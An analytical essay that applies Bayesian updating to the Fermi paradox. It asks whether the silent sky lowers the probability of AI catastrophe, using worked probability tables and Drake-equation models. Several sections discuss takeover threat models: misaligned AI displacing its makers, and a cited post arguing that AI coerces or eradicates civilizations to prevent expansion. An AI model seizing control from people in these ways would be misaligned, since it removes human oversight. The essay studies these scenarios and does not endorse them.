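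As a second illustration, suppose that someone uses these weights:

- 3 for expansionary misaligned AI
- 1 for other visible expansion
- 0.2 for quiet AI failure
- 0.5 for non-AI catastrophe
- 0.3 for survival without expansion

The weights again total 5, so this *expansion-heavy prior* is no more firmly held than the equal-weights prior. The two expansion outcomes now have a combined weight of 4, so the average value of q after the silence is 4/(5 + M).

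| Expansion-heavy weights | M = 0 | M = 1 | M = 10 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionary misaligned AI | 60% | 50% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Other visible expansion | 20% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Quiet AI failure | 4% | 6.7% | 14.7% | 19.9% |
| Non-AI catastrophe | 10% | 16.7% | 36.7% | 49.8% |
| Survival without expansion | 6% | 10% | 22% | 29.9% |
| *All AI catastrophe* | 64% | 56.7% | 34.7% | 20.2% |
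| *Quiet share of AI catastrophe* | 6% | 12% | 42% | 99% |

If civilizations are common, the silence makes an AI catastrophe much less likely, as well as changing its form. With ten silent neighbors, the probability of an AI catastrophe falls from 64 percent to about 35 percent, and the probability of a non-AI catastrophe rises from 10 percent to about 37 percent. Someone who had thought AI more than six times as likely to cause a catastrophe as everything else combined would now think the two about equally likely.

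### Where the lost probability goes

The two examples differ so much because the silence makes the expansion outcomes less likely but doesn't favor one quiet outcome over another. The quiet outcomes therefore share the lost probability in proportion to their prior weights. With equal weights, quiet AI failure has a third of the quiet group's weight, so it gains a third of what the expansion outcomes lose. With the expansion-heavy weights, its share is only a fifth.

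The size of AI catastrophe's loss also depends on the weights. With the expansion-heavy weights, ten silent neighbors reduce the share of expansionary misaligned AI by 40 percentage points and raise the share of quiet AI failure by only 10.7. Non-AI catastrophe gains 26.7 points and survival without expansion gains 16. With equal weights, expansionary misaligned AI loses much less, and quiet AI failure gains two thirds of that amount.

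The probability of non-AI catastrophe rises from 10 percent to 37 percent without any new information about pandemics or nuclear war. The increase comes from a judgment, made before looking at the sky, that a civilization that fails to expand is two and a half times as likely to have died in a non-AI catastrophe as to have suffered a quiet AI failure. More silent neighbors won't correct that judgment if it is wrong. As M grows, the probability of AI catastrophe approaches 20 percent with the expansion-heavy weights and 33 percent with equal weights, so the two people would never converge.

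Olson and Ord reach a related result in a model that also accounts for our own existence. They break q down into the chances of getting past a series of independent challenges that every civilization must face, and their update makes us more pessimistic about each challenge in the same way. The update raises the estimated risk of extinction as well as the chance that civilizations merely lose interest in space, so we can't read the result as purely good news.

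A small change in how we expect AI to behave can reverse the conclusion of the expansion-heavy example. An AI that spread only through Ivliev's small, quiet probes would belong with the quiet failures. If we allow for this by moving one unit of weight from expansionary misaligned AI to quiet AI failure, their weights become 2 and 1.2. AI catastrophe still starts at 64 percent, but after ten silent neighbors it falls only to 61 percent, and non-AI catastrophe rises only to 20 percent.

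Before looking, someone with the expansion-heavy prior would have given silence from ten neighbors a probability of about one in 1,000, while someone with equal weights would have given it about one in 15. If we were certain that there had been ten neighbors, the silence would favor equal weights over the expansion-heavy ones by a factor of 66. Since we are not certain, a person who strongly expects AI to expand can more easily conclude that the neighbors never existed than give up that expectation.

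### Refusing to choose the weights

Giving every outcome equal weight doesn't avoid these judgments, because the result depends on how we list the outcomes. Splitting non-AI catastrophe into war and everything else, for example, adds no information about AI, but it gives us six outcomes instead of five. Equal weights then put AI catastrophe at 33 percent instead of 40 percent before we consider the silence, and at 28 percent instead of 35.6 percent after ten silent neighbors.

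*Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) names two principles that a model of ignorance should satisfy. The *symmetry principle* requires us to treat outcomes alike when we know nothing that distinguishes them. The *embedding principle* requires that the probability of an outcome not depend on how we divide up the alternatives. The paper concludes that satisfying both requires imprecise probabilities, which means using a set of priors and reporting the range of answers they give.

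We can keep the total weight at 5 and allow every possible way of dividing it. Before the silence, the probability of expansionary misaligned AI could then be anything from 0 to 100 percent. After ten silent neighbors it can be at most 33 percent, because even a prior that put all its weight on that outcome would have 5 imaginary expansions against 10 real cases of silence. After 1,000 it can be at most 0.5 percent. But the probability of AI catastrophe as a whole could still be anything from 0 to 100 percent, since someone who thought that almost every civilization quietly ruins itself with AI would also have expected a silent sky.

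## Does the silence make AI catastrophe less likely, or only change its form?

Gregory Lewis thought the empty sky could be evidence about the overall danger of AI. In an addition to *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, he argued that two beliefs "lie opposed": that the Great Filter is still ahead of us, and that unfriendly AI is a major existential risk. If other civilizations had produced expanding AIs, we would see the results. So if the filter is ahead, many civilizations reached our stage without producing one, and expanding AI can't be what usually goes wrong. It could be the usual failure only if hardly any other civilizations have reached our stage.

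A small calculation shows where the opposition comes from. Suppose that there were either ten other human-stage civilizations within range or none. Suppose also that q, the chance that such a civilization leads to visible expansion, is either 0.5, nearly all of it from misaligned AI, or 0.001. The four combinations start out equally likely, at 25 percent each. After the silence they look like this:

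| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten neighbors | 0.03% | 33.1% |
| No neighbors | 33.4% | 33.4% |

The silence makes only the combination of ten neighbors and the high q implausible. Separately, the probability of each falls only from a half to a third. But the two are no longer independent. Before anyone looked at the sky, learning that the galaxy was crowded would have given us no information about AI. Now it would cut the probability of the high q from a third to one in a thousand, and learning that we are alone would raise it back to a half.

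So the argument challenges someone who holds both beliefs, who can answer it by giving up the late filter. Lewis knew this, and imagined a planet having one chance in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) of producing intelligent life, and that life having one chance in ten of getting safely through the arrival of superhuman AI. AI would then be a terrible danger even though the universe was almost empty for another reason. One commenter called the late filter "a big assumption, both uncertain and decisive if made."

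One can also keep both beliefs by expecting, as Bob did, that AI usually ruins its makers quietly. Lewis would need a separate reason to think quiet AI failures are rare before he could extend his argument to unfriendly AI in general.

Another commenter wanted the title to say that AI can't be the *only* great filter, because we might have passed one at the origin of life and still face an AI that would very probably kill us. A reply pointed out that this confuses a disaster with a filter, since a planet whose AI fills the galaxy has passed the filter. The reply uses the terms correctly, but the commenter is right that we could still face this danger. Most people who worry about AI are worried about that kind of disaster, whereas the silence is evidence about filters.

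### Friendly and unfriendly expansion look the same

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* goes much further than Lewis. It relies on two rules of thumb: humanity is not special, and long-running trends tend to continue. If AI continues on its current trend, it takes over the Earth and eventually changes a star in a way astronomers would notice. If we are not special, this has already happened in countless other places. Nobody has seen it, so the author expects some unknown limit to end the trend first, and concludes that there is "no good reason to worry about conventional x-risk".

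A commenter showed that similar reasoning can lead to the opposite conclusion, that the empty sky should make us *more* afraid of AI. The argument is that among at least 10<sup>22</sup> stars in our observable past, some civilizations must have wanted to expand until they reached us. None arrived, so something destroys civilizations, and AI is a strong candidate. The commenter didn't accept this argument, because an AI that had destroyed its makers would tend to expand as well. But the post has a matching flaw, because we see no civilizations that survived building AI, just as we see no AIs that defeated their makers.

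The formula for the probability of silence makes the symmetry exact. Let m be the chance that a human-stage civilization leads to expansionary misaligned AI, and a the chance of any other visible expansion, whether by aligned AI or by people. Then q = m + a, and

probability of silence = (1 − m − a)<sup>M</sup>.

The probability of silence depends only on the sum of m and a, so ten silent neighbors are as probable with m = 0.4 and a = 0.1 as with the values reversed. This is why both kinds of expansion fell from 20 percent to 6.7 percent in the example with equal weights. With the expansion-heavy weights, misaligned expansion was three times as likely as aligned expansion both before and after accounting for the silence. The silence is therefore no reason to think that an AI that reaches the stars will be aligned.

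The ratio can change if our prior links it to q. Imagine someone who is torn between two views of how civilizations develop:

- In the *runaway* view, half of all civilizations lead to visible expansion, and 90 percent of those expansions are misaligned.
- In the *cautious* view, a tenth of civilizations lead to visible expansion, and 10 percent of those expansions are misaligned.

Someone who starts with equal confidence in the cautious view and its alternative would consider misaligned expansion about three times as likely as aligned expansion. Ten silent neighbors favor the cautious view by a factor of more than 350, which leaves misaligned expansion only an eighth as likely as aligned expansion. The silence then looks like evidence for alignment. But someone else might think that civilizations that keep control of their AI nearly always expand into space, while misaligned AIs rarely do.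 In that case the same numbers apply with "aligned" and "misaligned" swapped, and the silence makes alignment look less likely.

A possible reason to prefer her view is that aligned AI could be harder to notice, because it must look after its makers and might leave inhabited worlds alone. However, few planetary systems are likely to be inhabited, and a slightly slower start makes no difference over billions of years. Suppose that half of all civilizations expand, and that we miss a tenth of aligned expansions but notice every misaligned one. The silence of ten neighbors is then 2.6 times as likely if all expansions are aligned as it is if all are misaligned. Compared with a world in which nobody expands, the silence is about 400 times less likely if all expansions are aligned and about 1,000 times less likely if all are misaligned.

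In the equal-weights example, the total probability of catastrophe rises even though AI catastrophe becomes slightly less likely. Expansionary misaligned AI, quiet AI failure, and non-AI catastrophe together start at 60 percent and reach 64 percent after ten silent neighbors. The total rises because quiet AI failure and non-AI catastrophe gain two thirds of the probability that both kinds of expansion lose.

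### If nobody can expand

Those calculations assume that a civilization can spread between stars if it wants to. A commenter under Lewis's post gave a reason it might not be able to. An industrial economy depends on mining, recycling, energy production, and many kinds of expertise, which rely on each other. Perhaps the smallest version that can sustain itself is too large to fit in a starship. In that case, a civilization could expand only as far as it could ship spare parts.

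Suppose that, before looking at the sky, we give a 10 percent probability to the idea that nobody can expand, and apply the equal-weights example to the other 90 percent. If nobody can expand, ten neighbors are certain to be silent. If expansion is possible, the equal-weights prior gives their silence a probability of about 6.6 percent. So

probability that nobody can expand, after the silence = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.066) ≈ 63 percent.

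The silence makes AI catastrophe only slightly less likely. In a world where nobody can expand, an AI that would have gone to the stars stays in its home system, but it has still displaced its makers, so the probability of AI catastrophe remains at its original 40 percent. Averaging this with the 35.6 percent for a world where expansion is possible gives about 38 percent.

The effect is much larger for someone with the expansion-heavy prior. That person's probability of AI catastrophe fell from 64 percent to about 35 percent when we assumed that expansion was possible. If we instead start with a 1 percent chance that expansion is impossible, observing ten silent neighbors raises that chance to 91 percent, and the probability of AI catastrophe falls only to 61 percent. The more strongly we expect AI to expand whenever it can, the more readily we should conclude from a crowded but silent region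 that expansion is impossible.

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* says that an AI would be unlikely to take over the Earth and then stop before it did anything visible from far away. It also says that our energy use has grown by seven factors of ten so far, and it expects an unknown limit to halt that growth within the next five to seven. This is a serious problem for the argument, because an AI might take over the Earth with no more energy than we use today and run into the same limit later, whatever its goals. One reply accepts that the future may be bounded but says that humans should still be the ones to have it.

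Whether 10 percent is a reasonable prior depends partly on how hard it is to reach another star and build a working industry there. Probes launched in the 1970s are already leaving the solar system. According to the post, nuclear rockets could plausibly reach a few thousand kilometers per second, roughly one percent of the speed of light, which is as fast as Ivliev's small probes would need to go. But building a working industry is harder than getting there, and nobody has tested whether a machine can do it after centuries in space.

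In a similar dispute, a critic of *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* complained that its prior for successful colonization was too pessimistic. The author agreed that the average was too low, but said that the prior also left too little room for very low values, which matter most after the update. Sandberg and colleagues give the general rule that the silence has the strongest effect on the most uncertain priors. If we are nearly sure that interstellar industry works, the silence can't change that estimate much, but if we think it could be almost impossible, most of the update can go toward that possibility.

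### If advanced AI is rarely built

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong gave another argument, which concludes that either the filter is early or AI is hard to build. He reasoned that an AI could easily colonize the universe, so the filter must come before a civilization develops AI. If AI is easy to build, we might already have it or be about to, so the filter must be behind us.

For the difficulty of building advanced AI to explain the silence, nearly every civilization would have to fail to build it in its whole history. A delay of a thousand years, or even a million, makes little difference in a galaxy as old as ours. Even if nobody could design a mind from scratch, a few species might have brains that were easy to scan and run on a computer, which would give them a kind of AI.

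The difficulty of building AI also can't explain the silence alone, because civilizations might expand with simpler machines. The explanation works only if nobody can expand without advanced AI. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a post from May 2026, supports this assumption by arguing that large-scale industry in space would take extreme amounts of computation for design, robotics, planning, and coordination. But the post also claims that anyone with that much computing power would build AI first, because AI would bring economic rewards sooner. The more expansion depends on computation, the harder it is to believe that a civilization could have the necessary computers and never develop AI.

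If this explanation were correct, most quiet AI failures would be less likely, and so would expansionary misaligned AI. The exception among quiet failures is AI-assisted extinction, which doesn't require advanced AI.

### If something else strikes first

Armstrong's choice leaves open the narrow possibility that civilizations reach our stage and then destroy themselves just before they build advanced AI. A commenter under Lewis's post suggested that 99.9 percent might do so in the century or so between the nuclear bomb and human-level AI.

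That would require civilizations to meet remarkably similar fates. Another commenter wondered whether we had already been lucky to survive the Cold War. Someone replied that surviving it didn't take nearly enough luck to explain why everyone else is dead, including any aliens who cooperate better than we do. Different species would also discover things in different orders, so some should reach AI before they had the means to kill themselves.

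A danger built into the laws of physics would affect civilizations more uniformly. One commenter imagined an experiment that every technological civilization eventually performs, wrecking its planet in a way nobody could foresee. A peaceful and careful species would be no safer than a reckless one. This would explain the silence very well, but nothing else supports the idea.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes a gentler filter in which species stop having enough children. A species at the top of its food chain has few offspring. Medicine keeps more of them alive, contraception makes having them a choice, and prosperity gives the species other things to do. Dougan fits a curve to human birth rates and extends it until it levels off at about 1.35 children per woman, below the 2.1 needed to keep the population steady. In his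 forecast, the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, falls to 10 million around 2549, and reaches 10,000 around 3002. He suggests alien species would follow the same path.

For that to happen, birth rates would have to stay low in every group for most of a thousand years. A minority that kept having large families, generation after generation, would eventually make up most of the population. Dougan thinks a recovery is possible but sees no evidence for one. His filter is also slow. The population would take about five centuries to fall to 10 million, which leaves us a long time to build AI and launch probes.

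Dougan recognizes this difficulty and asks why we don't see machines colonizing the galaxy. He answers that machines may remain tools, which will stop working when their last user dies. He then restates the Fermi paradox as a conclusion: "Machines will not become conscious, otherwise we would see them colonising the universe".

Expansion doesn't depend on consciousness, so this conclusion doesn't follow. A probe can mine an asteroid and build copies of itself without any inner experience, and a conscious machine might choose not to expand. In a reply to Raiden's *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016), the commenter turchin made the related point that an AI could release self-copying probes with fixed programs before it broke down, and these would keep spreading without it. A dying species could release the same kind of probe.

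If conscious and unconscious machines are equally likely to expand, the silence is not evidence about whether machines are conscious. If conscious machines would instead expand from half of all civilizations and unconscious ones from 40 percent, silence from ten neighboring civilizations favors unconscious machines by a factor of about six. But even if machines were unconscious, the chance of that silence would be only 0.6 percent, so we would still need another explanation for it. And if there were no neighboring civilizations, there were no alien machines to learn from.

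### If AI holds everyone back

*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* proposes that AI prevents expansion without necessarily killing anyone. The author divides explanations of the silence into those in which humanity is first and those in which some universal force stops civilizations like ours from leaving a large mark on the cosmos. The author finds it easy to believe that we are early but much harder to believe that we are first, and gives a modest probability to a mixture in which we are early and the force is weak.

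The author argues that AI is this force because civilizations get AI before they can expand on a large scale, and people left to themselves would never agree to stay small for long. So an AI powerful enough to impose a decision on a whole civilization must be preventing expansion. It could do this by eradication, persuasion, or coercion. Eradication would require an AI that wanted its makers dead but also wanted to stay small itself. Persuasion would have to work on everyone, permanently. The author considers coercion the most likely, because many different values could lead an AI to regard unlimited expansion as dangerous or wrong.

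A commenter objected that we don't see civilizations of AIs either, so whether AI dominates people is a separate question. AIs may destroy themselves in their own wars and accidents, or they may have reasons to stay inconspicuous. Another participant answered that if AI dominates people, one explanation covers both, but otherwise we need one for why people don't expand and another for why their AIs don't. The commenter replied that biological creatures are badly suited to long journeys in space, so their absence needs little explaining.

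The objection is stronger than the answer. A dominating AI could explain why *people* don't expand into space, but nearly every such AI would also have to choose not to expand, and the post simply assumes that AIs would converge on values that lead to that choice.

Some writers have argued that AIs might not spread through space. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio, who wrote in 2024 that our machine successors need not be aggressive or expansionist, because natural selection will not shape them. The post replies that their argument depends in part on the assumption that natural selection will not apply. That assumption is doubtful if AIs can copy themselves, because those that spread would leave more copies than those that stayed home. After a few million years, most AIs would be descendants of the ones that spread. *The Dark Planet* claims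 instead that unlimited spreading is either physically impossible or suicidal, and that an advanced civilization would do better to build virtual worlds at home. If spreading is physically impossible, we are back to a world in which nobody can expand, but if it is only unwise, the argument explains the silence only if almost every AI is wise enough to avoid it.

One of Lewis's commenters wondered whether an earlier species' AI lets young civilizations reach our level but go no further. If so, the silence would not require thousands of AIs to agree. But the AI limiting our future would be someone else's and would have been here for a very long time, so we could learn little from it about how our own AI would behave.

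The domination post argues that the silence is evidence against futures in which free people flourish without limit alongside AI that doesn't dominate them. It concludes that alignment researchers should concentrate on making coercion more likely than eradication, and on making that coercion humane. This doesn't follow, because the silence is evidence against *visible expansion*, and free people might survive for a very long time without it, especially if travel between stars is impossible for everyone.

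### How the choice of explanation changes the answer

The table repeats the 10 percent calculation for each of the four explanations. Each time, we give one explanation 10 percent and the equal-weights example the other 90 percent, and we assume that the explanation would make silence certain. We count lasting loss of control to AI as a catastrophe even if nobody dies.

| Explanation with a 10 percent prior | AI catastrophe before the silence | After ten silent neighbors |
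|---|---|---|
| Nobody can expand | 40% | 38% |
| Advanced AI is almost never built | 36% | 13% |
| A non-AI catastrophe almost always strikes first | 36% | 13% |
| AI almost always takes control and prevents expansion | 46% | 76% |

In every row, the silence raises the probability of the explanation from 10 percent to 63 percent. The results differ only because the explanations have different consequences for AI. Further silence could not help us choose among the four explanations, since they all predict it equally well. We would have to study rockets, AI, and the causes of war instead.

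If we give each of the four explanations a prior of 10 percent, the silence raises each to about 23 percent and lowers the probability of AI catastrophe from 38 percent to 35. If we then move the 10 percent prior from "nobody can expand" to "AI takes control and prevents expansion", the silence raises the probability of AI catastrophe from 44 percent to 49.

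## If civilizations are rare, why does the silence say almost nothing?

The calculations so far have assumed an average of ten neighbors. Suppose instead that the expected value of M is 0.01, so that a region like ours contains another human-stage civilization about one time in a hundred. If half of all human-stage civilizations expand, the probability of silence is e<sup>−0.005</sup>, or 99.5 percent. If only one in a thousand expands, it is 99.999 percent. The Bayes factor for q = 0.001 over q = 0.5 is therefore about 1.005, compared with 147 for an average of ten neighbors. Someone who started with even odds between the two values would end up 50.1 percent confident in the lower one.

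Even the most extreme pair of values, q = 0 and q = 1, gives a Bayes factor of only e<sup>M</sup>, which is about 1.01 here. So Alice, who thinks half of all civilizations release an expanding AI, and Bob, who thinks nearly all AIs stay home, could not settle their disagreement by looking at the sky.

### When we don't know whether anyone was there

We don't know that M is small, either. Suppose we give even odds to M = 10 and M = 0, and return to the example with equal weights on the five outcomes. Ten neighbors would all stay silent with a probability of about 6.6 percent, while an empty region is certain to be silent. So

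probability of ten neighbors, after the silence = (0.5 × 0.066) / (0.5 × 0.066 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 6 percent.

The probability of AI catastrophe is 35.6 percent if the neighbors existed and 40 percent if they didn't. The chance that they existed is only 6 percent, so the overall probability is 39.7 percent, down just 0.3 points from 40. The probability of expansionary misaligned AI falls from 20 percent to 19.2. The silence is strong evidence against the neighbors' existence but very weak evidence against dangerous AI.

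The table shows how sure we would have to be of the neighbors before the silence changed the risk from AI by much.

| Initial confidence in ten neighbors | AI catastrophe after silence, equal weights | AI catastrophe after silence, expansion-heavy weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 64% |
| 50% | 39.7% | 64.0% |
| 90% | 38.3% | 63.7% |
| 99% | 36.1% | 61.4% |
| 100% | 35.6% | 34.7% |

With the expansion-heavy weights, nearly the whole drop happens between 99 percent confidence that the neighbors exist and certainty. Someone who expects AI to expand thinks ten neighbors would all stay silent only one time in 1,000, so even if they gave an empty region just a 1 percent chance beforehand, it becomes the more likely explanation for the silence. The effect is stronger with more neighbors. With equal weights, 1,000 neighbors would all stay silent about one time in 84,000, so someone who was 99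 percent sure they existed should conclude that they almost certainly never did.

If civilizations are rare, the silence is also weaker evidence for explanations that put its cause in our future. We gave a 10 percent prior to the idea that AI almost always takes control and prevents expansion, and ten silent neighbors raised the probability of AI catastrophe from 46 percent to 76. If there is only a 50 percent chance that those neighbors existed, the same silence raises the probability of catastrophe to just 50 percent. The probability that nobody can expand rises from 10 percent to 17 instead of 63.

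### Spreading M over many orders of magnitude

A choice between ten neighbors and none describes our ignorance crudely, since the expected number might be a million or one in a trillion. We can instead give the expected M a log-uniform prior from 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup>, which assigns about 4 percent probability to each of the 26 factors of ten in that range.

Averaged over that range, the probability of silence is 77 percent if q = 0.5 and 87.5 percent if q = 0.001. The Bayes factor is about 1.13, even though one value of q is 500 times the other.

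For any given q, silence is likely while the expected number of expansions, Mq, is well below 1, and very unlikely once it is well above 1. When q = 0.5, the changeover comes near M = 1, with about 20 orders of magnitude below it. When q = 0.001, it comes at an M of several hundred. The lower q therefore makes silence likely across an extra 2.7 orders of magnitude, on top of the 20 where it was already likely. Each time we divide q by ten, we add one more order of magnitude to that stretch:

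probability of silence ≈ (19.75 + log<sub>10</sub>(1/q)) / 26.

The approximation holds as long as q is well above one in a million. The constant is slightly less than 20 because the changeover is gradual. The probability of silence depends on q only through its logarithm, so even large differences in how often civilizations expand barely change it.

In the equal-weights example, this prior for M lowers the probability of AI catastrophe from 40 percent to 39.96 percent, while the chance that the expected M exceeds 1 falls from 23 percent to about 2 percent.

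The result depends on how far down the range goes:

| Range of expected M | Silence if q = 0.5 | Silence if q = 0.001 | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−100</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> | 94% | 97% | 1.03 |
| 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> | 77% | 87.5% | 1.13 |
| 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> | 26% | 59% | 2.3 |
| 1 to 10<sup>6</sup> | 4% | 46% | 11 |

Raising the upper end would make silence less likely for both values of q but would barely change the Bayes factor, so the dispute is about the lower end. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) warns of the same weakness in a related problem, where the conclusions depend strongly on an arbitrary choice of the prior's range.

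Published ranges for how often civilizations appear differ enormously. Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude from 10<sup>10</sup> down to 10<sup>−100</sup> as equally plausible for the rate at which human-stage civilizations appear in a given volume of space, and they acknowledge that even this range could be too narrow. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) uses a range of only seven orders of magnitude for the rate at which expanding civilizations appear. It also explains that such wide ranges are reasonable because multiplying many rough estimates compounds their uncertainties, so the product can be wrong by far more than any single estimate.

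These figures are calculated without the self-indication assumption, which would give extra weight to worlds with more observers. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) show that, with log-uniform priors, a similar weighting makes it almost certain that life is abundant. Under the rule they prefer, life could still be rare.

### The Drake equation with honest error bars

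The best-known defense of a wide range comes from Sandberg and colleagues. They start from the Drake equation, which the radio astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961 to estimate N, the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that we could detect now:

N = R<sub>*</sub> × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L.

People usually multiply together a single best guess for each factor, which can mislead badly, as a toy example shows. Suppose nine factors determine whether a star produces a civilization, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the midpoints gives each star a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold 100 civilizations, and the chance that it holds none is about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time. The average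 is still 100 civilizations because a minority of draws produce very crowded galaxies.

Sandberg and colleagues then applied this idea to the real equation in two ways. They began with other researchers' guesses, drawing a value for each factor at random from the literature, multiplying the values, and repeating this many times. The median result was 100 civilizations and the mean was 53 million, but N fell below 1 in 30 percent of the draws. In 10 percent, it was so low that we would probably be alone in the observable universe. Published estimates of N run from 0.0003 to 100 million, and about two thirds are above 100, yet the published values for the factors leave a substantial chance that the galaxy is empty.

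For their main estimate, the team chose ranges that reflect what scientists know about each factor:

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R<sub>*</sub> | Stars that form each year | 1 to 100 |
| f<sub>p</sub> | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n<sub>e</sub> | Earth-like planets around each of those stars | 0.1 to 1 |
| f<sub>l</sub> | Fraction of those planets where life begins | Almost 0 to almost 1 |
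| f<sub>i</sub> | Fraction of living planets that produce intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| f<sub>c</sub> | Fraction of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

All the factors have log-uniform priors except f<sub>l</sub>, which drives the result. The team treats the origin of life as a chemical accident that happens at a rate λ per unit of volume and time. With a volume V of suitable material and a time t, the chance that life begins at least once is

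f<sub>l</sub> = 1 − e<sup>−λVt</sup>.

The available time is uncertain by about three orders of magnitude. The volume is uncertain by at least twenty, because life might have been able to start anywhere in an ocean or only in thin films near a source of heat. The rate λ is even more uncertain. If the first living thing required a long molecule to form by chance, the waiting time grows exponentially with the molecule's length, so a modest uncertainty about the length becomes a very large uncertainty about the rate.

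They represent this with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The center is deliberately optimistic. The curve assigns half of the probability to life beginning at least once on a typical planet, about 41 percent to rates below one in 100 billion planets, and the remaining 9 percent to rates in between.

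The resulting mean for N is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. There is a 52 percent probability that N is below 1, counted here as being alone in the galaxy, and a 38 percent probability that we are alone in the observable universe. Setting every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature lowers these probabilities only to 41 and 32 percent. On this view, an empty sky needs no special explanation.

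But N counts only civilizations that are detectable now, whereas M includes those that died long ago. If N were 0.01 and each civilization lasted 1,000 years, about 100,000 would have come and gone over ten billion years. The 52 percent is therefore not the probability that M is below 1. A rough calculation from the same ranges gives about a 43 percent chance that M, the expected number of human-stage civilizations in the galaxy's whole history, is below 1. Even a much lower probability would be enough to make the silence unsurprising.

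### Which factor takes the blame

Sandberg and colleagues then updated their prior on several versions of the silence. In the table, f<sub>l</sub> and L are medians.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | f<sub>l</sub> | L (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 |
| No civilization at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| No civilization within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 450,000 |
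| No galaxy-wide engineering in the Ĝ survey | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10<sup>−19</sup> | 900,000 |
| No settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10<sup>−38</sup> | 1,000,000 |

Hearing nothing from nearby stars hardly changes the estimates, but finding our region untouched makes it almost certain that we are alone in the galaxy. Depending on the update, the median for f<sub>l</sub> falls by a factor of between 7 and 10<sup>37</sup>, while the median lifetime of civilizations never falls by much more than half. The team concludes that the improbable step is probably in our past and that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct.

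The cut falls on f<sub>l</sub> because its range extends much further down than the others'. Suppose there are 10 billion planets within range. Let p be the chance that a planet produces a human-stage civilization, and suppose that silence requires pq to be below one in 10 billion. If p could lie anywhere in the 100 orders of magnitude below 1, and q anywhere in the four below 1, the silence lowers the typical value (the average on a logarithmic scale) of p by a factor of 10,000 and that of q by only 3 percent. If p could span only eight orders of magnitude, the typical q would fall by a factor of about 20, because a small p could no longer easily account for the silence by itself.

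Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion can change if our uncertainty about the past steps spans less than seven orders of magnitude, or if f<sub>c</sub>, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, turns out to be radically uncertain.

The fraction of civilizations that become visible from far away, f<sub>c</sub>, depends partly on what their AI does. A range of 0.01 to 1 excludes the possibility that nearly every civilization loses control to an AI that never leaves its home planet. Someone who considers this a serious possibility would need to extend the range below 0.01, and some of the explanation for the silence would then shift from the origin of life to events still ahead of us.

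The team's settlement model also limits what it could find. The formula depends on N divided by L, the rate at which detectable civilizations appear, so L cancels out. The median lifetime stays at a million years because this evidence could not change it. We therefore can't use the result to judge whether civilizations die before they have time to settle the galaxy, which is what a late filter would involve.

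*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) presents a newer model in which the past steps have less room to vary. Planets move through four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life, and a "Space Age" in which civilizations can send and receive signals. They can also fall back to an earlier stage. Spahn and Teufl use the model to calculate the chance that we would have received a signal from within 500 light-years during the roughly 65 years we have been able to listen.

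In Spahn and Teufl's simulation, the average time before life begins ranges over only four orders of magnitude, from a million to 10 billion years, and so does the average time that life stays primitive. They ran 100,000 random combinations of settings and selected those with a chance of contact of 5 percent or less. In these cases, life tends to start and develop slowly, but extinctions of all life are also more common and Space Ages are short. Because the simulation leaves so little room for life to be rare, the lack of contact is also evidence against long-lived civilizations. Spahn and Teufl were studying radio contact, not testing the seven-orders limit, but their result is what the limit would lead us to expect.

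### Is the range for life too wide?

The software company Lumina rebuilt the 2018 model and got a 48 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, while the original gave 52 percent. Lumina could not find the cause of the discrepancy, but a difference in units would explain it. In Lumina's version, the middle half of the distribution for origins of life per planet runs from about 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. A standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, or about 22 orders of magnitude, produces that range. The original paper describes a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, which would give roughly 52 percent.

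Lumina's more serious objection is that both widths are implausible, because they imply that life begins almost everywhere or almost nowhere. Under the milder assumption that life begins on exactly 16 percent of habitable planets, Lumina found a 17 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. If the fraction is uncertain but averages about 9 percent, the chance is 23 percent. In both cases we are probably not alone, but it would not be very surprising if we were.

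With these milder assumptions, Lumina's updates on the silence made little difference. But Lumina could not reproduce the settlement update, by far the strongest in the original paper, so this result doesn't show that the silence is weak evidence in general.

The printed formulas may be part of the problem. As printed, the settlement formula keeps the probability of silence at two thirds or higher, so it could raise a 52 percent chance of being alone to only about 62 percent. The formula that should give the probability of finding no civilization within a given distance instead gives the probability that there is one. Lumina also points out that the formula for the galaxy survey does not depend on N, although a more plausible version appears in a supplement. The reported 99.6 percent is still reasonable for the settlement evidence, because if any detectable civilization would settle the galaxy,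 an unsettled galaxy can have had hardly any.

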